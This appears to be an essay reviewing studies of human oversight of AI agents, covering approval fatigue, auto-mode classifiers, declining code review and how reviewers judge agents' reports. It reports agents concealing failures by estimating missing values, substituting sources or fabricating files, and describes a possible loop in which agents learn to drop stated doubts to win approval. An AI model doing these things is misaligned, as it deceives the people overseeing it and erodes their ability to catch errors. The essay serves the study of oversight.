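The first half of the argument is about design. A user has to get her own work done while judging the agent's accuracy, approving its actions and anticipating their consequences. The agent produces plans, reasoning and records of its actions faster than she can read them. Companies tell users to double-check the results but, in Mitchell and colleagues' view, give them almost no way to do it well. The interviews support this, since even experienced developers gave up following the agent's work closely.

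The second half extends Bainbridge's irony that automation leaves operators out of practice for the emergencies they are there to handle. People who delegate a task look for evidence and weigh alternatives less often, and beginners may never learn to do the task. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, so any loss of practice could add up.

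The evidence for this half is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on fading skills and vigilance across several fields, including a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But writing an essay with AI differs from supervising an agent, and brain connectivity doesn't measure how many errors someone catches. Much of their evidence about agents comes from interviews and users' own accounts. A direct test would follow two groups of reviewers for months, one using agents and one not, and give both the same faulty work to check at the start and the end.

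Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Suppose tired officers quickly approve reports that read "income verified" but send back reports that list three doubts. If the agent's developer treats approval as a sign of good work and trains on it, the agent will learn to leave out the doubts, even if nobody intends this. Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a risk and don't claim to have observed all of it.

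### What people approve

Claude Code can ask for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 3% of the commands were bad, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

Anthropic's experiment is more informative. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit would explain the drop, but the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, but 13.6% is still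 a very low catch rate for obvious dangers.

Many users have stopped reviewing individual commands. Anthropic found that 62% had used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for Bash shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

An earlier Anthropic study looked at how users' behaviour changes with experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. A summary of the study on jc-aiwiki puts the figure at more than 40% for people with at least 750 sessions. These experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for new users.

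Experienced users therefore seem to move from approving each step to stepping in when something looks wrong. This is some evidence for an objection that Mitchell and colleagues consider, which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. But an interruption rate, like an override rate, doesn't show whether people intervene at the right moments. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, on which the agent needs more correction.

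### Fewer, more important decisions

If people approve hundreds of small requests with little scrutiny, designers could stop asking about most of them and save people's attention for decisions that matter. This is a strong reply to the claim that agents push people out of the loop, and Anthropic's data give it some support. Users who reject only 3% of permission requests reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval.

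Anthropic has since made "auto mode" the default for many users. In this mode an automated classifier checks each action, and the user has to approve actions manually only if the classifier keeps blocking the agent. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

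| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers' judgement to the classifier's would have stopped only six (about 5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. Asking people to approve every step is therefore a poor backup to a classifier as well as a poor first defence.

The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often auto mode blocks harmless ones. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in longer uninterrupted sessions. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, it reports serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

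The 39% doesn't show how well people make the more important decisions or how often they catch errors, since a user may reject a plan because she has changed her mind or prefers another approach. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested plan review directly by giving 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. Before giving their final verdict, some participants answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither.

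People who answered questions about the assumptions accepted flawed work least often. The difference was significant compared with the what-if group, but not compared with people who answered no extra questions. The data therefore do not fully support Ghosh and colleagues' conclusion that the assumption questions reduced overreliance. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, although the group that answered them accepted flawed work most often.

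Reviewing a good plan also can't show the officer what goes wrong later. "Add up twelve months of earnings" is the right plan for the builder, and she should approve it. If the agent then fails to open one of the statements, she can find that out only from the log, the report or the statements themselves.

People are also starting to let AI judge which decisions are important. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 25% used AI to prioritise which changes to focus on. This could save a lot of time, but if the AI that sorts the changes misses the same problems as the agent that wrote them, a person may never see the worst ones.

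Human oversight may help more when the person knows something the agents don't. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a person worked with a team of agents. The agents often diagnosed problems through code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense. The person detected modest shares (12%, 12% and 26%) of the noticed errors made by one group of agents, but a second program reading the same logs might have missed some of the errors the person caught.

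### Twice as many changes, a steady share of reverts

Companies may judge oversight by results. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI. The average active developer's monthly pull requests (proposed code changes) rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Under their strictest assumptions, the researchers attribute a gain of roughly 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI, and they can't tell how much of the rest was due to AI.

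The share of pull requests that were reverts, meaning changes that undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Each developer's reverts grew 1.4 times, but pull requests as a whole grew faster. If reviewers had started letting through much more bad code, we might expect the share to rise. Yet reviewing had changed a great deal:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
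| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes a company reverts can stay steady while human oversight gets much worse. Suppose developers used to submit 100 changes a month, of which 10 were faulty. Reviewers caught 6, and the company later reverted the other 4. Now the developers use AI and submit 200 changes a month, but only 12 are faulty because the AI writes better code. Reviewers catch 4, and the company reverts the other 8. The company reverts 4% of changes in both cases, but the reviewers' catch rate has fallen from 60% to 33%, and twice as many faults reach customers.

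That example assumes the company eventually finds every fault. But somebody has to notice a problem before reverting the change, and people may notice fewer problems in code nobody has read. Developers can also fix a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, though He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes were for old faults or new ones. After an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature, which is mildly reassuring.

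He and colleagues reasonably conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, and warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The study is good evidence that a company can ship far more code with less human review without reverting a larger share of it, but it doesn't show whether the remaining reviewers catch errors.

The shift away from human review extends beyond one company, but it may depend more on the developer than on whether AI wrote the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined about 2,100 open-source AI projects on GitHub. People reviewed roughly 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the data were weighted by contributor. Among people who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%,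 but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use.

### The agent's report as an explanation

A reviewer with little time will rely on the agent's own account of its work. That account is an explanation, and it can be unfaithful, just as a list of reasons for a loan refusal can be. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), one study participant used a web-browsing agent to order food. The participant believed the log, which recorded three items added to the cart, but the cart contained only two.

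Another task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the participants in those attempts noticed.

Omissions are particularly hard to catch. Suppose the loan agent can't open the builder's August statement, which covers his busiest month, and fills the gap with the average of the other eleven. It reports, "Annual income of £31,000, calculated from bank statements." The officer can check the sum and find it correct. The agent doesn't mention that a month is missing, so she has no reason to look for it.

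Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that agents can also conceal failures more actively, by giving unsupported results, substituting other sources for ones they couldn't get, or fabricating files. If the loan agent invented an August statement, the officer could open it and still not see the problem.

An agent can leave something out of a report without trying to mislead. Agents can only keep a limited amount of text in view, so during long sessions they have often replaced earlier work with a summary. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* notes that each summary can omit details about why a fix failed. The agent may no longer have those details when it writes its final report. OpenAI addresses this by letting the model keep notes that carry over from one stretch of work to the next.

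Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried to design better reports. In their second study, 12 people used three kinds of summary to judge whether an agent's answers were right. They recognized 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format came with different questions, so the ranking is tentative. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes that process easy to see, but it may not show a mistake made within a step.

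For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the checklist, with links from each item to the relevant part of the log. Another 12 people used this interface for half their questions and an ordinary log for the other half.

| | Ordinary log | Checklist with links |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 77% |
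| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The first two rows aren't in the paper, but they follow from its averages. The new interface helped people catch errors faster, but not catch more of them. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from people accepting more right answers. People were also more confident when they were wrong, which could discourage them from checking further. With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement or harm.

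Better design alone can't fix one weakness of the checklist. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues prepared it by hand from the agent's own log, so if the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the item got a green tick. A tick next to "twelve months of statements" would make users even less likely to suspect the builder's missing month.

### Designing the job around the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools would help, but think employers also have to change how people work. Several of their proposals match the evidence on approvals. They would reserve sign-off for actions that require human judgement, let software check the rest, and group related actions so that a person can review them together. They would also have people record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, although experiments on this kind of cognitive forcing have had mixed results.

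Other proposals are meant to preserve skills and attention. Employers could have people regularly do the task without AI, rotate them between jobs and enforce breaks. The loan officer might process one file in ten by hand. That would use up some of the time the agent saves the bank, and nobody has shown how much practice is enough. Mitchell and colleagues would also remove targets that reward volume and prevent people from giving approvals that benefit them. The company that He and colleagues studied had such a target, which counted completed changes regardless of how carefully anyone had reviewed them.

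Mitchell and colleagues' most useful proposal may be to plant known errors in an agent's work and count how many the reviewer catches. This would measure the catch rate directly, which approval rates and reverts can't do. A reliable estimate requires a fair number of planted errors. If a reviewer catches 3 out of 20, the measured rate is 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. The employer also has to remove any planted errors that the reviewer misses. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to score well without becoming better overseers.

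The same method can test the agent's reports. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving an agent a task it can't complete, such as summarising a deleted file, to see whether it reports the failure. The bank could remove one month's statement from a test application and check whether the report mentions the gap.
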